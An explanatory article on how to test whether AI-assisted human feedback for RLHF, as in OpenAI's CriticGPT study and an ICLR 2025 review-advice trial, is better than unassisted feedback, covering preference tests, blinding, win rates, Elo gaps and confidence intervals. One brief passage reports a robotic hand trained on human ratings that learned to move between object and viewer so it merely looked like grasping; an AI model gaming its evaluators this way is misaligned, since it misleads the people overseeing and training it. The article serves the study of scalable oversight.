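# How to tell whether AI-assisted human feedback is better than unassisted feedback

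## What AI-assisted feedback is and why its quality is hard to measure

Companies that build chatbots and coding assistants pay people to judge what their models produce, then train the models on those judgements. In AI-assisted feedback, a person makes these judgements with help from an AI system, which often lists possible flaws in the answer under review. The help is meant to make people miss fewer flaws. It is hard to find out whether it does, and whether the resulting judgements are better than those the same people would make alone. Researchers have used several different tests, which may give different results.

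### How human judgements train a model

The judgements are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into three steps. The developer first samples outputs from the model and collects human evaluations of them. Most commonly, a rater sees two answers to the same request and picks one. This choice is recorded as a label, Z, which is 1 if the rater prefers the first answer and 0 if not.

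Next the developer trains a reward model, a separate model whose job is to predict the labels. It assigns each answer a score r, and in the usual set-up the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the recorded labels as closely as possible. In the last step, the developer uses reinforcement learning to adjust the original model so that its answers score highly, usually with a penalty for changing too much. During this step, the reward model's scores replace the raters' judgments.

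Developers train models on labels because nobody can write down exactly what people want from an answer in a form that a computer can optimise. Lambert therefore calls preference data a proxy signal in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

The scores reflect what raters picked, which may not be what was right. Suppose one answer to a programming request is secure and another is neater but has a security hole, and seven raters in ten overlook the hole and pick the neater one. The best-fitting reward model then scores the insecure answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 points, and reinforcement learning pushes the model towards insecure code. Ten times as many labels from the same pool of raters would only make the 0.85 estimate more precise. Random mistakes, such as a few raters clicking the wrong button, do less harm because they shrink the gap between good and bad answers without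 reversing it.

### What an assistant adds

People working alone miss many errors. Casper and colleagues cite one experiment in which evaluators of machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time, and another in which people overlooked security holes that AI coding assistants had introduced. The problem also grows as models improve. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that as ChatGPT became more accurate, its mistakes became subtler and the comparisons that RLHF needs became harder to make.

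One response is to train a model to write critiques. A critique is a written account of the problems in an output. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did this at OpenAI with a model based on GPT-4, which they named CriticGPT. In their example the user wants a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the folder "/safedir". The core of ChatGPT's answer, shortened, was this:

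```python
safe_dir = os.path.abspath("/safedir")
full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
if not full_path.startswith(safe_dir):
    raise FileAccessError("not allowed")
# otherwise open the file and return it
```

The comparison only checks whether the path's characters start with "/safedir", so the function also opens "/safedir2/passwords.txt", which is in a different folder. A rater in a hurry could easily mark the answer as correct, because the code has a full path, a comparison and an error message for bad cases. CriticGPT's comment on the `startswith` line warned about folders with similar names and about symlinks (entries in a folder that redirect to a file somewhere else). It recommended `os.path.commonpath`, which compares paths folder by folder, or a more robust method.

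The rater no longer has to find the bug, only try one bad path and see whether the complaint holds. The rater still needs to be careful, because the critique identifies two real dangers but the one fix it names removes only one of them. `commonpath` handles the similar names, but on its own it does nothing about symlinks, because `abspath` does not follow them.

*Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) uses bug-finding to illustrate a more general principle, that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI and one of the main proponents of assisted feedback, grants that the principle has exceptions. His essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* mentions signatures, which are easier to write than to authenticate. It also leaves open whether reviewing code is easier than writing it when the reviewer isn't allowed to run the code, a possible exception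 that matters more here.

Assistance can take other forms. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) lists chapter summaries for people judging a summary of a book they have not read, and quotations with links for people checking facts. In the CriticGPT experiments, researchers pre-filled the reviewer's form with the critic's comments. Reviewers commonly kept these comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added new ones.

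AI assistance does not necessarily improve feedback. CriticGPT sometimes described bugs that did not exist, and OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after reading these descriptions. OpenAI had already warned in its 2022 post that assistance could amplify even subtle biases in the assistant. In the example of the ten raters, a critic that reliably flags the security hole might reduce the number who choose wrongly from seven to two. But a critic that reliably raises a false alarm about some harmless coding pattern would push all the raters towards the same mistake.

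Assisted feedback differs from AI feedback, where a model picks the better answer and no person is involved. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) uses separate notation for human and AI labels and defines bias as any difference between the AI's preferences and human ones. That definition makes sense if unassisted people are the standard, but it doesn't work for judging assisted feedback, because assistance is meant to change what people would have said alone. If assisted and unassisted labels differ, a tester knows that the assistant had an effect but still needs another way to tell whether the effect was good.

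### Three meanings of "better"

"Better feedback" can mean feedback that is closer to the truth. A rater's judge accuracy is the share of their judgements that match an answer known to be right. This is easy to measure for some tasks, such as those where one can check an answer by running a program. Many other tasks have no known right answer to check against, and *Users as Annotators* (2025) observes that ground-truth labels for preference data often do not exist. Leike's essay puts agreement between labellers on tasks from OpenAI's customers at around 70–80%. Some of the remaining disagreement is presumably error and some is taste, but one can't tell from the figure alone how much is due to each.

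"Better" can also mean that other people prefer the feedback. A second rater compares what the first rater wrote with and without AI help and says which is better. This method is attractive because it can be used for any task. But a preference combines several qualities that can conflict. McAleese and colleagues describe two hypothetical critiques of the same faulty program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while the other contains two minor quibbles and no errors. Sensible people could choose either, depending on how much a false alarm matters to them.

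People can also prefer behavior that only looks correct. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that people trained by rating flat images of its movements. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to move between the object and the viewer. On screen this looked like grasping, so a second viewer with the same images would have approved too.

Finally, better feedback can mean feedback that produces a better model after training. This is what the developer ultimately wants, and it is the most expensive to establish. McAleese and colleagues say that an ideal evaluation would run RLHF with and without critique assistance and compare the final models. The cost kept them from doing this, so they assumed that raters who catch more bugs will produce data that trains a better model. They note that this assumption might fail because critics may remove some human biases but introduce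 new ones, and consistent new biases could make the training worse.

Suppose, for example, that unassisted raters label 20% of comparisons wrongly, with the errors spread at random across all kinds of request. With help, the same raters get only 10% wrong, but every error involves the same harmless code pattern, which the assistant always marks as a flaw. The raters' accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%. Yet a reward model trained on the unassisted labels would still rank good above bad for every kind of request, because correct labels outnumber wrong ones in each kind. A reward model trained on the assisted labels would get the ranking backwards for comparisons involving that pattern, and reinforcement learning would steer the model away from good code.

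Even if the case is atypical, it shows that higher accuracy does not settle the question about training. Preference is even less direct evidence on that question. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) looks back on the CriticGPT work and separates how helpful people found the critiques from what he cared about, which was whether the critiques made people more accurate judges.

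### The measurement problem

In 2018, Jan Leike and several colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI assistants to evaluate a model's work and, where necessary, further assistants to evaluate those assistants. The aim was to extend RLHF to tasks that people cannot easily evaluate. Leike argued for the method again in his March 2022 post "Why I'm excited about AI-assisted human feedback". The post's central worry, reproduced in the collection *Lessons from Jan Leike*, is that people who cannot evaluate what a system is doing cannot know whether it is doing what they intended. By August 2022, training models to assist human evaluation was one of three pillars of OpenAI's published approach to alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions.

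By the time of Leike's talk in February 2023, the pressing practical question was whether raters get more help from a model that writes critiques or from a chatbot they can consult, and how anyone could tell. Leike said that measuring progress calls for tasks with three properties. They should come from the real world, so that the result is about something that matters outside the experiment. They should be too hard for people to judge directly, since otherwise the assistant has nothing to do. And they should have a known answer, or some other way to tell whether the assisted people got it right.

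These demands conflict. Usually nobody knows the answer to a real task that people cannot judge. When a real task does have a known answer, it is often because somebody found the answer without much help. McAleese and colleagues had this problem with bugs that earlier raters had caught in ChatGPT's code. The bugs were natural, but they were typically easier to spot because a person had already spotted them once. A tester can instead create a hard task with a known answer, for example by hiding a bug in working code, but bugs made this way may be unlike the ones models make.

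A preference test keeps the real, hard task and replaces the known answer with a second rater's opinion. This makes the test widely applicable, but its main weakness is that the second rater faces the same hard task as the first.

In the 2024 talk, Leike added that some of the alternatives will stop working. Expert labels require someone who knows more than the ordinary rater, and at some point there may be no such person. Checking outcomes is fine for a short program, but carrying out an AI agent's plan to find out whether it would hurt someone could cause that harm.

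The main kinds of test divide up as follows:

- In a preference test, second raters compare assisted and unassisted feedback on the same item without knowing which is which, so it measures what other people prefer.
- In a planted-flaw test, the tester puts an error into an output on purpose and checks whether raters find it, which measures closeness to the truth for that kind of error.
- In an expert-label test, often under the name "sandwiching", the tester compares the judgements of ordinary raters with those of people who know the subject better.
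- In an outcome test, the tester establishes the right answer by seeing what happens, for instance by running the code, and counts how often raters had judged correctly.
- In an adversarial test, the tester trains a model to produce flaws that are as subtle and as severe as possible, and measures how many get past the raters.
- In a benchmark test, the tester scores a reward model trained on the labels against a fixed set of comparisons with accepted answers.
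- In a training test, the developer trains one model on assisted feedback and another on unassisted feedback and compares the two, which measures the effect on the final model directly.

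## How a second-rater preference test is run

The CriticGPT study is a good model for running a preference test because McAleese and colleagues published the form their second raters filled in.

### Collecting the two sides

The assisted and unassisted raters have to review the same programs, since otherwise one group might get easier ones. One person can't review the same program both ways, because the second review would benefit from the first. Each program therefore needs two first raters, one of them chosen at random to get help. Giving each rater help on a random half of their programs also works, and it keeps a few unusually good raters from all ending up in one group.

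The first raters in the CriticGPT study were contractors from the pool that produced training data for ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about fifty minutes per critique. They could run the code, consult manuals, or decline a task. They declined 4% of tasks, typically because the text wasn't in English or the task was broken. Any test of this kind should track refusals, because if unassisted raters skip the hardest programs and assisted raters attempt them, the two groups no longer cover the same items. McAleese and colleagues do not say how they chose who would get help on which item, so their comparison may reflect differences between the raters as well as the effect of the critic.

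In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 assisted and unassisted judgements on 3,957 questions with known answers. They ran the two conditions as separate studies on the recruitment site Prolific, and their records do not establish that participants were randomly assigned between them. They therefore call their comparisons observational and do not claim that assistance caused the differences.

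They also found two faults in their data handling that could have been mistaken for effects of assistance. On one set of factual questions, they had accidentally included older data in the unassisted group, giving it 7.26 responses per question against about 3.15 in the assisted groups. They scored each group's most common answer to a question, which favored the larger group. (If each person is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of seven 87%.) On another set, the software discarded answers typed in an unexpected format. This removed 25.8% of the unassisted answers but only 0.08% of those from one assisted group, whose interface limited what people could type, and it explained most of that group's apparent advantage. A preference test could go wrong in the same way if the tester discarded critiques that didn't quote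 a line of code and the assistant always quoted one.

Random assignment helps only if the tester compares the randomly assigned groups. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) randomly selected about half of the peer reviews for the machine-learning conference ICLR 2025 to receive AI-written advice, mostly on making vague comments more specific. Two researchers then compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. But this comparison left out the control group, which received no advice, and included only reviewers who had revised their reviews and adopted more than 60% of the advice. Only 26.6% of the reviewers who received advice revised their reviews, as did 9.4% of the control group.

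Second raters would have to compare final reviews from the two random groups, including those by people who ignored the advice, to measure the effect of offering it. The choice of comparison can matter a lot, since reviews grew by 80 words on average when reviewers revised them after advice, but being selected to receive advice added only about 14 words.

### Showing the feedback to a second rater

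In the CriticGPT study, each second rater saw four critiques of the same program together, with no indication of who or what had written them. The form asked the rater to score each critique from 1 to 7 on these points:

- whether it pointed out a particular bug, which the form described
- whether it missed any clear and severe problems
- whether it contained a nitpick
- whether it contained an invented problem
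- how concise it was
- how good it was overall, relative to the other three

The rater also wrote a short rationale, and more experienced reviewers checked a random sample of the work.

Four critiques make six possible pairs, so one sitting yields several comparisons. The researchers used the scores only to see which critique in a pair was rated higher, because people's ratings are more consistent within one comparison than across many. For example, one rater may give a 5 where another gives a 3. But a critique that scores 2 for completeness beats one that scores 1, just as a 7 would, so a win doesn't mean the critique was good.

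The second raters came from the same pool as the first, but McAleese and colleagues barred them from judging their own critiques in the evaluation. This was sensible because when contractors ranked three machine critiques alongside one made from their own bug descriptions, during the collection of training data, they typically rated their own higher than independent raters did. Occasionally a contractor admitted that a machine critique was more helpful or comprehensive. The researchers don't say how much higher contractors rated their own critiques. Blinding would not have prevented this bias, since people recognise what they have just written.

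Screen position can also affect the result. If the assisted critique always comes first, a rater who tends to pick the first option will seem to prefer assistance. McAleese and colleagues do not mention shuffling the order. *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) lists two remedies for AI judges, which are to assign positions at random or to ask twice with the order swapped and count a tie if the verdict changes. Random positions carry over easily to human raters, but asking twice doesn't because people remember their first answer.

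*Deep Academic Survey* (2026) describes fuller precautions for a test in which experts ranked machine-written literature surveys. The researchers removed method names and identifying file names, then labeled the surveys A, B and C. They changed which letter stood for which system from topic to topic, so an evaluator who noticed that B was the polished one couldn't assume the same on the next topic. They also shuffled the topics and withheld the automatic scores until the evaluators had submitted their rankings. Evaluators could declare a tie only if they found no meaningful difference in overall quality, not just because both surveys were acceptable.

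Ties can be common. In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues had people score conference reviews on a seven-point scale, and 29% of the pairs the researchers examined were ties. The CriticGPT researchers counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. Under this rule, 10 wins and 90 ties give a win rate of 55%, and so do 55 wins and 45 losses, even though raters had almost no preference in the first case and disagreed strongly in the second. It therefore helps to report ties alongside the win rate. *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that build interactive scenes from video, reports them separately.

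The result also depends on how ties are counted. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work, reports that expert graders found 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's deliverables better than or as good as a human expert's. That figure counts each tie as a full win, so it would be lower if ties counted as half.

### When the feedback is only a label

The CriticGPT test compared critiques, which a second rater can read side by side. A bare label such as "answer A is better than answer B" contains no explanation to compare. If the assisted and unassisted raters both chose A, their labels are identical. If they chose differently, the second rater can only decide which label is right by judging the two answers, which repeats the original task.

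Suppose assisted and unassisted raters label the same 100 items and agree on 80. Second raters prefer the assisted label on 13 of the other 20, so assisted feedback wins 65% of the disputed items. If the tester counts each of the 80 agreements as a tie, worth half a win, the win rate across all 100 items is (13 + 40)/100, or 53%. Both figures are correct, so the tester has to say which one they are reporting.

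Adjudication can be slow. The expert graders in Patwardhan and colleagues' study took over an hour per comparison. Sending only the 20 disputed items to second raters saves time, but the tester then learns nothing about the 80 items on which both sides agreed and may have made the same mistake. The second rater should see only the request and the two answers, since the earlier labels add no evidence and might sway the rater.

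Second raters may prefer assisted critiques even when the assisted labels are no better. A rater with a critic's help may describe the flaws in a bad answer more fully and still choose the same answer as before.

### Leaks in the blinding

A file's style can reveal its source even after names are removed. Patwardhan and colleagues gave their graders unlabelled files but acknowledge that the graders may have recognised some sources. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. The researchers left these traits in because they did not want to alter the style or content of the work.

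*People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) measured how well people can spot machine writing. Annotators read 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. Five people who often used language models for writing identified 92.7% of the machine-written articles and mislabelled about 4% of the human-written ones. Four people without that experience identified 56.7% and mislabelled 51.7%, which is close to guessing. The experienced readers relied mostly on words common in AI writing and on formulaic structure, and they still recognised machine writing after a machine had paraphrased it.

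Comments on code are shorter than articles, and it may be harder to tell whether an AI wrote them. But contractors who rate chatbot output for a living probably resemble the experienced readers. The assisted contractors in the CriticGPT study also often left the critic's comments unchanged, so the second raters saw the critic's own wording.

Length is an even simpler clue to which critiques involved AI. In the CriticGPT training data, machine critiques of programs with inserted bugs averaged about 310 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 126 for human critiques. A second rater who guessed that the longest critique involved AI would probably be right often, and their trust or distrust of AI could then affect which critique they prefer.

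A tester can check for leaks by asking second raters, once they have finished, to guess which feedback was AI-assisted. If they do much better than chance, the blinding has failed. Fixing a leak is harder than detecting it. A common template can remove differences in format, but cutting long critiques might delete real findings. Comparing only critiques of similar length would leave out the cases where the assistant helped someone find more bugs.

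### From a win rate to an Elo gap

Second raters in the CriticGPT study preferred assisted critiques to unassisted ones in 60.4% of comparisons, with ties as halves, on programs whose bugs earlier raters had caught. McAleese and colleagues also express preferences as Elo scores, a scale best known from chess. If A has score R_A and B has score R_B, the estimated chance that a rater prefers A is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

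Turning this around gives the gap for a known win rate:

R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(P / (1 − P))

For 60.4%, the ratio is 0.604/0.396, or about 1.525. Its base-10 logarithm is 0.183, and multiplying by 400 gives a gap of about 73 Elo points. The curve is the same as in the reward-model formula but uses different units, so one point of reward difference is about 174 Elo points.

With only two sides, the Elo gap is the win rate on a different scale. Elo is more useful with several sides, because the gaps add up. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 above C, each beats the next 64% of the time and A should beat C 76% of the time. Real preferences may not follow this pattern. If A is thorough, B is concise and C is careful, raters might on the whole prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of Elo scores can reproduce that.

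### Reading the interval

McAleese and colleagues give an interval of 58.0 to 62.8 around the 60.4% figure. This is a 69% interval, so a reader who assumes it is the more usual 95% will think the result is more precise than it is. The interval extends 2.4 points either side of the middle. In a normal distribution, 69% of the probability lies within about 1.015 standard errors of the mean, so the standard error is about 2.36 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 4.6 points, each way. That gives roughly 56% to 65%, or an Elo gap of between roughly 40 and 108. The whole interval is still above 50%, which would mean no preference.

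The true uncertainty may be larger, because the judgements are not all independent. If the assistant happens to catch a spectacular bug and ten second raters all prefer the assisted critique of that program, their judgements are mostly evidence about one program. Fifty judgements from a second rater who loves long critiques mostly reflect that person's taste.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a correction for scores that come in groups, or clusters:

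SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄) )

SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of judgements, s_{i,c} is the score of judgement i in cluster c (1 for a win, ½ for a tie, 0 for a loss) and s̄ is the average score. The added term is about zero when judgements in the same cluster are unrelated, and grows when they tend to fall on the same side of the average. If they are always identical, each cluster counts as a single observation.

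A standard error of 2.36 points is about what 430 independent comparisons without ties would give. If the comparisons instead came from 43 programs with ten judgements each, and judgements of the same program had a correlation of 0.2, the standard error would grow by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.2), or 1.67, and the 95% interval would become about 53 to 68. If all ten judgements of each program always matched, the interval would be about 46 to 75, which includes 50, the value for no preference.

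The CriticGPT intervals come from a bootstrap, a method that redraws the data at random many times and measures how much the result varies. McAleese and colleagues do not specify whether they redrew comparisons, programs or contractors. Redrawing single comparisons ignores the fact that the same programs and contractors appear in more than one comparison. Redrawing programs accounts for the repeated programs but not the repeated contractors. *Video2World* redrew the source videos but not its three raters, so it describes the intervals as applying to this group of raters.

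Having the same raters judge many items can widen a confidence interval more than having the same items judged by many raters. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators each judged 20 pairs of stories, giving 140 judgements for each result. If these had been independent, a 95% interval near 50% would have extended about 8 points each way. The researchers accounted for both kinds of repetition and got substantially wider intervals, and only 5 of the 18 excluded 50%. For overall preference, the correlation between votes on the same pair was 0.03, and in six of the fitted models the estimated variation between pairs was zero. Much of the widening therefore probably came from annotators who consistently leaned one way.

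Some data sets contain few repeated items. In the public Arena votes that *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) examines, over 99.9% of the prompts in well-sampled model comparisons have only one judgement each. But professional raters often work for the same vendor, in the same region and under similar conditions, and according to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), nobody has directly measured how correlated their judgements are. We therefore can't calculate exactly how much to widen the CriticGPT interval, and 56 to 65 is best treated as the narrowest plausible range.

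### One overall preference or several questions

An overall preference is easy to report and can reflect qualities that nobody thought to put on the form. But each second rater must decide how much the different qualities matter. McAleese and colleagues told their raters to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks, but these aims conflict. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but longer critiques were also more likely to include nitpicks and invented problems.

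Suppose the assisted critique in every pair finds one more real bug than the unassisted one but also raises one false alarm. If 60% of raters care more about the bug than the false alarm, and all raters always choose accordingly, assisted feedback gets a 60% win rate, which measures the raters' priorities. Asking about each quality separately would give a 100% win rate on completeness and 0% on avoiding invented problems. A developer could then apply their own weights, although McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the right ones for training are unknown.

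Some separate questions are more reliable than others. The CriticGPT raters agreed much more about whether a critique had caught the bug described on the form than about completeness, nitpicks or invented problems. This makes sense because checking a critique against a written description is easier than searching a program for what the critique missed.

Asking separate questions doesn't remove the effect of length either. Goldberg and colleagues took ten reviews from the NeurIPS 2022 conference and padded them from an average of 268 words to 755, for instance by repeating the summary in other sections and copying in the paper's abstract. They randomly assigned 458 evaluators to score either an original or a padded version. The padded version had the higher overall score in 64% of the possible pairings, counting ties as half. The figure rose to 71% when evaluators scored whether the review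 covered everything it should, the largest effect on any question, even though the padding covered nothing new. If assisted critiques are longer and win on completeness, the tester should therefore also count the verified problems in each critique, which padding can't increase.

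## What preference tests of assisted feedback have found

The CriticGPT study compared critiques by contractors alone, by contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments, and by CriticGPT alone. The results date from June 2024 and apply to GPT-4-class models. A critic built on a current model would probably catch more bugs, so the comparison between the three groups matters more than the exact percentages.

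### Assisted and unassisted code reviews

McAleese and colleagues report three win rates on programs whose bugs earlier contractors had caught. The last column shows their 69% intervals widened to 95%, as before.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first side | Published 69% interval | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted contractor against unassisted contractor | 60.4% | 58.0 to 62.8 | 56 to 65 |
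| CriticGPT alone against unassisted contractor | 62.8% | 60.5 to 65.1 | 58 to 67 |
| CriticGPT alone against ordinary ChatGPT, asked for a critique | 62.7% | 59.6 to 65.8 | 57 to 69 |

Second raters preferred critiques that involved CriticGPT, but they don't seem to have liked them any better when a person had worked on them. The critic alone beat unassisted contractors 62.8% of the time and the assisted contractor beat them 60.4% of the time, a difference well within the noise. The researchers report no direct comparison between the critic alone and the assisted contractor, but the Elo formula gives an estimate. Dividing their odds against unassisted contractors (1.69 to 1 and 1.53 to 1) gives odds of about 1.1 to 1 in favor of the critic alone, or a win rate of about 52.5%. On overall preference alone, a developer would have little reason to pay for the contractor's time.

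Answers to the other questions on the form suggest that contractors contributed by removing some, but not all, of CriticGPT's false alarms. Contractors wrote substantially more complete critiques with help than without it, though no more complete than CriticGPT's own. Their assisted critiques contained more invented problems and nitpicks than unassisted ones, but fewer than CriticGPT's. (The researchers give these results as bar charts, without exact figures.) Consistent with this, contractors deleted pre-filled comments more often than they added new ones.

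The critic also had a setting that controlled how much it complained. For each program the software produced 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + m × number of criticised passages

A larger m favours longer critiques, which are more complete but contain more false alarms. The researchers tried four values of m, which gave averages of two, three, four and five criticised passages. The main results use the value that averaged four, and critiques produced with another value might have won more or fewer comparisons.

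For a given level of completeness, critiques from assisted contractors had fewer false alarms than the models could achieve by themselves at any of these settings. This is a better argument for keeping the contractor than the 60.4% figure, and a measure of overall preference alone would not show it.

McAleese and colleagues thought unassisted contractors did worse than the models mainly because they made fewer comments. They ranked gaps in the contractors' knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, second and the difficulty of the bugs third. If they are right about the main reason, some of the benefit of assistance might be available without any AI. A tester could check by adding a third group of contractors who get no help but have to raise at least four issues per program.

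The win rate also depends on which programs are tested. Second raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to unassisted ones 62.8% of the time on bugs that people had already caught, and more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, which were more severe and harder for people to spot. Neither set contained correct programs, although the researchers note that many of ChatGPT's answers have no severe problems. On a correct program, the assistant has no bug to find but can still raise a false alarm. Suppose half the answers in real use are correct, and second raters prefer the assisted critique on only 40% of those. The overall win rate would then be about 50%, even if the 60.4% rate held for the faulty half.

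### What the second raters knew

Second raters saw a description of the known bug, here called a reference flaw, written by the person who had planted it or first caught it. McAleese and colleagues illustrate their method with a function that should return a list of n separate empty lists. A contractor changes it so that all n entries are the same list, which means editing one edits them all. One critique explains this bug, and another criticizes the function's name for not being descriptive.

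A second rater who has read the description can see immediately which critique is more useful. Without it, a rater who doesn't know this quirk of Python might think the complaint about the name was safer. But the description covers only the known bug. If a critique raises a different problem, the second rater has to work out from the code whether it is real.

In ordinary use, raters can't be shown a description of the bug, because nobody has found it yet. The second raters in this test were therefore better informed than most second raters would be, and the 60.4% figure doesn't measure what they would have preferred without the description.

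### How much the raters agreed

McAleese and colleagues measured agreement on overall quality by counting how often two raters preferred the same critique in a pair. They broke ties at random, so raters who were only guessing would agree 50% of the time. Contractors often disagreed about which critique was better when the critiques were of low-rated ChatGPT code and the contractors had no reference flaw. They agreed significantly more on programs with planted bugs, for which they had a reference flaw.

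Breaking ties at random lowers measured agreement somewhat. If two raters agree 80% of the time when both have a preference, but at least one calls a tie in 30% of pairs, measured agreement is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50%, or 71%.

The description probably contributed to the higher agreement, but the two sets of programs also differ in other ways. The planted bugs were more severe than the natural bugs that people had caught, and raters may find it easier to agree about a severe bug with or without a description. A cleaner test would give the same pairs of critiques to two random groups of raters and show only one group the description.

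For the separate questions on the form, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that allows for the agreement one would expect by chance:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, the average difference between two ratings of the same critique. D_e is the expected disagreement, the average difference between two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. Alpha is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if two ratings of the same critique are no more alike than two random ratings, and it can fall below 0. For a yes-or-no question, each difference is 0 or 1. On a seven-point scale, the gap between 1 and 7 can count as larger than the gap between 6 and 7, although McAleese and colleagues don't specify how they counted these gaps.

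Suppose two raters say whether each of ten critiques contains an invented problem, and they agree on eight. If 10 of their 20 answers are "yes", two answers drawn at random differ with probability (2 × 10 × 10)/(20 × 19), or 0.526. Alpha is then 1 − 0.2/0.526, which is 0.62. Now suppose both raters say "no" to eight critiques and split on the other two. They still agree on 80% of the critiques, but they never agree that a critique contains an invented problem. Only 2 of the 20 answers are "yes", so two random answers differ with probability 0.189 and alpha is −0.06.

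The findings about the benefits and drawbacks of assistance depend on ratings of completeness, invented problems and nitpicks. Raters agreed much less on these, as measured by alpha, than on whether a critique had caught the described bug. Averaging many ratings evens out random disagreements, but it doesn't correct a bias that raters share, such as assuming that a long critique must be complete.

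Low agreement also affects how to read the 60.4% itself. Suppose that for each program most raters would favour one of the two critiques, and that any one rater picks this favourite with probability q. Two raters then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². If the assisted critique is the favourite on a share f of the programs, its win rate is

fq + (1 − f)(1 − q)

If q is 0.72, raters agree about 60% of the time, and a 60.4% win rate means the assisted critique is the favourite on about 74% of programs. If q is 0.9, they agree 82% of the time, and the same win rate means it is the favourite on only 63%. So when raters are inconsistent, a modest win rate can conceal quite a widespread preference. These figures don't measure whether the favourite is also the more accurate critique.

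### How OpenAI described the result

In OpenAI's CriticGPT study, a second trainer preferred the critique written with CriticGPT's help more than 60% of the time. OpenAI's post gives this result further down, after announcing the study with the broader claim that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". Most readers would take that to mean that assisted people did the job better in 60% of cases, perhaps by catching more bugs.

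The data support an even narrower claim. The programs were fairly short, mostly in Python, and each had a bug that an earlier contractor had caught. A second contractor who knew about the bug rated the assisted critique higher in about 60% of comparisons, counting ties as half. I think "outperform" would be fair if the researchers had scored contractors against right answers and the assisted ones had scored higher. They tried something close to this with contest programming problems, but critiques did not significantly help contractors pick the correct program.

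The announcement's claim rests on more than a bare preference, because the second raters knew about one real bug and also judged the assisted critiques more complete. OpenAI correctly writes that assisted people produce more comprehensive critiques than people alone and fewer hallucinated bugs than the model alone. The second comparison is easy to misread as showing that assistance reduces people's false alarms, but assisted contractors raised more of them than unassisted contractors did.

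The paper's abstract and OpenAI's post both report a 63% preference for CriticGPT's critiques, but in different comparisons. The abstract compares them with human critiques (62.8% in the table), and the post compares them with ChatGPT's (62.7%). Neither comparison includes people assisted by AI.

### AI advice to peer reviewers

In the ICLR 2025 study, Thakkar and colleagues tested a system that asked reviewers for more specific comments, pointed them to passages that might answer their questions, and flagged unprofessional remarks. Unlike CriticGPT, which looks for flaws that the rater may have missed, it was designed not to suggest new criticisms of a paper. Five language model instances built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 drafted, merged, checked and formatted the advice. The system seldom told reviewers that they had misunderstood a paper, because the researchers required it to be certain and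 to quote the passage that proved the mistake.

The researchers randomly divided the papers into three equal groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews would get advice. This put 22,467 reviews in the advice group and 22,364 in the control group. About 16% of the reviews in the advice group got no advice, mostly because the system rated them good enough already. Keeping these reviews in the group keeps the comparison random, but makes the measured effect of the advice smaller.

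The second raters, who preferred 89 of the 100 revised reviews, were AI researchers. They could judge from the text whether a comment had become clearer or more specific, but they would also have had to study the submission to judge whether the comment was correct. Thakkar and colleagues don't say that they did.

In one published example, a reviewer had complained that a paper dealt only with classification and neglected other visual tasks. The system suggested two questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted them in word for word. This made the comment more useful to the authors but didn't change the reviewer's opinion of the paper. In another example, a reviewer had asked how the method performed on the language model Llama. The system pointed out that the paper seemed to have results for Llama 2, so the reviewer asked about Llama 3 with a particular dataset instead. The advice prevented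 a mistake, but a second rater could confirm this only by opening the paper.

The 89% also comes only from reviewers who took up most of the advice, and just 26.6% of those who received advice revised their reviews at all. Even if every revised review won 89% of the time, and each unrevised one counted as a tie, the win rate across all of them would be

0.266 × 89% + 0.734 × 50% = 60.4%

The 60.4% figure matches the CriticGPT figure by coincidence, but it shows how much of the gap between the two headline numbers could come from the choice of cases. It still leaves out the control group.

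In *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, a post on the conference's blog, Zou and Thakkar write that the advice improved review quality in 89% of cases. They don't say how the researchers selected the reviews.

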